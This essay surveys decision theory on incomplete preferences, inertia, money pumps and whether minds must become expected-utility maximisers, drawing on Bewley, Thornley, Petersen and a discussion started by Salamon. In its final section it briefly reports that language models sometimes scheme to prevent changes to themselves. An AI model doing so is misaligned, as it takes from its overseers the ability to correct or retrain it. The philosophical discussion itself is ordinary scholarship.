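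That leaves many pairs of options unranked, so Bewley added an inertia assumption that the agent keeps to the status quo unless it prefers an alternative. Suppose its credence in s ranges from 0.4 to 0.6. At 0.4 B is better by 2, and at 0.6 A is better by 2, so the agent stays with whichever project it has. If weak evidence lowers the range to 0.38–0.58, it still stays. An agent working on A moves to B only when the top of the range falls below 1/2, and it returns to A only when the bottom rises above 1/2. The agent still switches abruptly, but small fluctuations no longer make it switch.

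This differs from a near-tie. At p = 1/2, a maximiser would take whichever project someone improved by a penny. Bewley's agent would stay on A even if B paid an extra unit for certain, because A would still be better at p = 0.6. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, calls this a preferential gap. For example, someone may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and adding a dollar to the egg may not change that.

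Bewley thought his theory explained why people who disagree so rarely bet with each other. Two maximisers with different credences should always be able to find a bet that both want. But two of Bewley's agents will bet on an event only if one agent's lowest probability for it is above the other's highest.

Bewley's agent is also safe from circular trades. Each trade it accepts is an improvement under every credence it allows, so a chain of trades cannot lead back to the start. But Bewley claims only that rationality permits inertia, not that it requires it, and he gives an example in which inertia and poor foresight together do harm.

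A woman decides how much to borrow against her future income, which will be 3 in a bad year and 5 in a good one. Her credence in a bad year covers the range from 1/6 to 1/3. She ignores a small chance that someone will later offer her insurance that costs one unit in a good year and pays two in a bad one. Borrowing 2 is then a reasonable plan, since no other plan she has considered is better on every credence in her range. When she is offered the insurance, she refuses it, because it isn't worth buying if the probability of a bad year is only 1/6. Yet planning to borrow slightly more and insure if she could would have been better on every credence in her range.

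Bewley concludes that she should not have ignored the insurance, however unlikely it was. But nobody can foresee every option, and he thinks more powerful computers would not help much, because people lack imagination. For agents that cannot plan completely, he defends inertia more modestly, as something a sensible person might adopt to simplify life.

### Looking back at refused options

An agent with preferential gaps can also lose through a short series of trades. Let A− be project A minus 1 unit and A+ be project A plus 1 unit. An agent whose credence covers 0.4 to 0.6 prefers A+ to A and A to A−, but has no preference between B and any of them. If it chooses arbitrarily whenever it has no preference, it may swap A for B and then B for A−, losing 1 unit. An agent with inertia avoids this loss by refusing the first swap, but it would also refuse to swap A for B if it could then exchange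 B for A+.

Thornley suggests a rule that prevents the loss without inertia. The agent must not choose anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. An agent that gave up A for B will therefore refuse A−. Thornley proves that this rule never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades and its own later choices.

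The rule never requires an agent that foresees its later options to act against its preferences. Suppose the agent turned down A to reach a choice between B and C, and the rule forbids B because B is worse than A. The rule could conflict with the agent's preferences only if C were worse than B. But then B and C would both be worse than A, and an agent that foresaw this would have kept A.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, gives a more general rule. The agent considers whole plans and first rules out those that are unacceptable to it now. It then rules out any that, from an earlier point of view, were worse than another remaining plan. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The result extends to uncertain outcomes, but for an agent that picks its favourite plan afresh at each step, it also requires that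 the probabilities of events do not depend on what the agent plans to do after them.

| Rule | Where the agent may end if offered B for A, then A− for B | Where it may end if offered B for A, then A+ for B |
|---|---|---|
| Choose arbitrarily when there is no preference | A, B or A− | A, B or A+ |
| Bewley's inertia, with each offer a surprise | A | A |
| Thornley's rule | A or B | A, B or A+ |
| Petersen's rule, with both offers foreseen | A or B | B or A+ |

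McClennen's resolute agent is protected in the same way. It adopts the best plan at the outset and carries it out even against its later preferences. These trades don't require resoluteness, because an agent that planned to take B and keep it does not prefer A− to B when the second offer comes, so it can keep to the plan without acting against its preferences.

These rules make an agent's decisions depend on its past. Two agents that both hold B, with the same credences and utilities, may respond differently to A−, because only one of them turned down A to get B. A moment-by-moment maximiser would ignore that history. Hedden might answer that an agent's memory of what it refused is part of its present state of mind, but the agent would still be using that memory as a restriction on its choice rather than as evidence about the options.

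An agent that follows such rules for long enough may also come to act like a maximiser. Wentworth once held that an agent could refuse to trade anchovy pizza for mushroom, or mushroom for anchovy, without doing anything wrong. *Why Not Subagents?*, by Wentworth and Lorell, retracts this and says that incomplete preferences do imply a dominated strategy. Petersen replies with the example of a mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water and arbitrarily sets off towards the hay. Once it is walking, we can predict where it will end up, but this does not show that it preferred the hay. A commenter on Petersen's post objects that the mule still completes its preferences, only at the first step.

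The objection may not matter much to the dispute about steadiness. Bratman recommends something close to choosing arbitrarily between two acceptable projects and then carrying the chosen one through. Francis and Gustafsson's *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (2025) shows that theorists still disagree about how an agent with preferential gaps should choose between gambles.

### From avoiding losses to maximising

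Supporters of expected utility often say that an agent must either maximise it or follow a dominated strategy. Thornley examined the theorems they cite and found that none implies this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not mention losses. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. A commenter replied that every theorem has assumptions, and proved that an agent immune to money pumps cannot have circular preferences. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that an agent can have non-circular preferences without maximising expected utility.

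The inference also fails for the continuity condition. Someone who will always pay a penny to remove a risk of disaster, however small, violates continuity. A trader could make money from her caution, but she isn't guaranteed to lose by it, because she gets the extra safety she paid for.

Even when a money pump is possible, avoiding it may not be worth the effort. An exploiter has to know the agent's preferences and control something the agent wants. Someone in that position often has easier methods, such as lying, which work on a perfect maximiser too. The agent would also have to make all its preferences consistent, which takes computation it could use for something else.

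Company boards show that competition does not always eliminate inconsistency. If one director ranks three plans X, Y, Z, another ranks them Y, Z, X and a third ranks them Z, X, Y, then majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Boards still vote by majority, presumably because such cycles rarely do much damage or because voting has other benefits. An agent under competitive pressure may therefore become consistent mainly in situations that it meets often and in which mistakes do serious harm.

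Many philosophers would say that this misses the purpose of a money pump, which is to show a fault in the agent's preferences whether or not anyone exploits it. Arbital has an argument that needs no exploiter. In it, a hospital administrator wants only to save as many lives as possible. If he spends $1,000,000 on a transplant that saves one life and turns down a $100,000 machine that would save three, he could save more lives by moving the money. To avoid such waste, he has to act as if he put a consistent price on a life, apart from complications when an option is too large for his remaining budget.

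The waste that inertia causes is a better argument against it than any money pump. Suppose an agent ignores a gain of 1.9 that would require giving up nothing, because the gain is below its margin for reconsidering, and on the same day gives up 0.5 to get something worth 0.6. It would have been 1.8 units better off if it had done the opposite. The agent can only defend this by arguing that finding gains of 1.9 would have taken more effort than they were worth. Arbital accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation in complicated problems, so the disagreement is about how large the waste is compared with the effort of avoiding it.

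### Anything can count as maximising

Any agent whose behaviour a computer could reproduce can be described as a utility maximiser, which seems to make the whole dispute pointless. At each moment, we assign utility 1 to the act the agent is about to take and 0 to every other act, so the agent always takes the act with the highest utility. By this test, an agent that stays on A at p = 0.49 out of habit is a maximiser, and so is one that flips a coin, once we know how the coin landed.

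The man with the pizza is also a maximiser if we say that he values pineapple most at the first trade, onion most at the second and mushroom most at the third. On this description he did not lose a penny for nothing, because he bought a sequence of slices he wanted. If we can describe outcomes however we like, everyone is a maximiser and no one is ever exploited.

A commenter on Salamon's *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?* points out that whether a series of trades exploits an agent depends on which outcomes we say it cares about. The threat of exploitation therefore cannot show that the agent ought to care about those outcomes. The three trades are a mistake if the agent cares only about pizza and money, but they may not be if it also cares about the order in which it gets the slices.

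For a similar reason, Bewley objects to treating all behaviour as maximisation. He distinguishes the claim that people's behaviour serves the preferences they have from the claim that preferences generate all their behaviour. He thinks the second claim is very unlikely to be true unless it is true by definition, and that definition implies that people acting under threat of violence are doing what they want.

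The construction is useless for prediction, because we have to know what the agent will do before we can write down its utility function. A simpler function is informative because its predictions can be wrong. Suppose that an agent stays on A when p is 0.46 and leaves when p is 0.44. It might value the projects' payoffs and lose 1 unit whenever it switches, or it might have a habit of ignoring any credence within 0.05 of a tie. An experimenter could test these hypotheses by raising both payoffs from 10 to 20. If the first is right, the agent will now leave A once p falls below 0.475, whereas the habit would keep the threshold at 0.45.

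Whether reluctance to switch is part of an agent's utility function or a result of how it makes decisions is therefore partly an empirical question. An agent that dislikes change in itself should be willing to give something up to avoid it, and should be just as reluctant when it has plenty of time. If the agent is reluctant because not switching saves thought, more time or easier comparisons should make it less so. The effect of the pauses in Cheng and colleagues' game suggests, though not conclusively, that much of the players' persistence was not a preference.

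The utility function does not need a separate term for time spent thinking. An agent that deliberates for a day loses a day of work on its project, so the project's yield already reflects the loss. The same is true of time spent relearning a task after switching. Including these losses in the description of the world keeps the utility function simple and lets us say that the agent would do better with a faster computer or a better habit. If we instead say that the agent likes whatever its mechanism makes it do, we can no longer criticise the mechanism.

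### One form of mind or several

Salamon asks whether maximisers are only one of several stable forms a mind can take. She uses "VNM-agent", after von Neumann and Morgenstern, for an agent that has a fixed utility function and always takes the option with the highest expected utility. Language models sometimes act a little like this, for example by scheming to prevent changes to themselves. Salamon wonders whether any sufficiently intelligent mind would act this way, or whether language models and people are imitating simple mathematics they have learned to admire. She guesses that several simple pictures of a mind could each reinforce themselves for a time, because those who believe in one get better at following it.

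One possible alternative is an economy. It has no fixed utility function, since people with different goals gain and lose money and influence. It also violates the independence condition, a point Salamon takes from Scott Garrabrant. People who fear a flood spend money preparing for it, so they have less influence over what happens if there is no flood. Adding a risk of flood therefore changes what the economy produces in dry years. Economies still become more capable over time. Salamon says she knows of no mathematics that explains how an economy would protect itself against invaders and thieves, but she also knows of none that explains how a maximiser would stop parts of its own mind from acquiring new goals.

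A commenter called habryka replies that an agent fits expected-utility theory, roughly, if nobody can trap it in a Dutch book, whatever the design of its mind. Such an agent can still care about how its mind runs. Salamon answers that people who apply the theory usually picture an agent that lasts and controls itself without effort, whereas real agents have to work to stay in control. A ruler who chooses unpopular policies may lose power, and a company that hires creative scientists has to use resources to keep them working towards its goals. Here too, people disagree about whether the effort of running a mind is one more consequence for the agent to weigh or a limit on what sort of agent it can be.

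Steven Byrnes thinks the answer depends on what the agent cares about. An agent that cares only about the distant future will, other things being equal, affect it more than one that also cares about keeping its word today. Salamon doubts such agents would take over. A mind that wanted only to map one branch of mathematics might do best by creating researchers who were curious about mathematics in general, because it would not have to supervise them so closely.

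Other commenters treat consistency as one pressure among several. A mind may also have to cooperate with others, hold its own parts together and work within its limits, and these pressures may favour habits or promises that a maximiser would drop. One commenter still expects a single elegant theory to replace expected utility, because the world usually has more order than people can imagine before they find it. Salamon replies that biology often has several good solutions to one problem, such as eyes, sonar and a sense of smell. She would most like to see a proof that other kinds of mind are stable, but none of the replies provides one.
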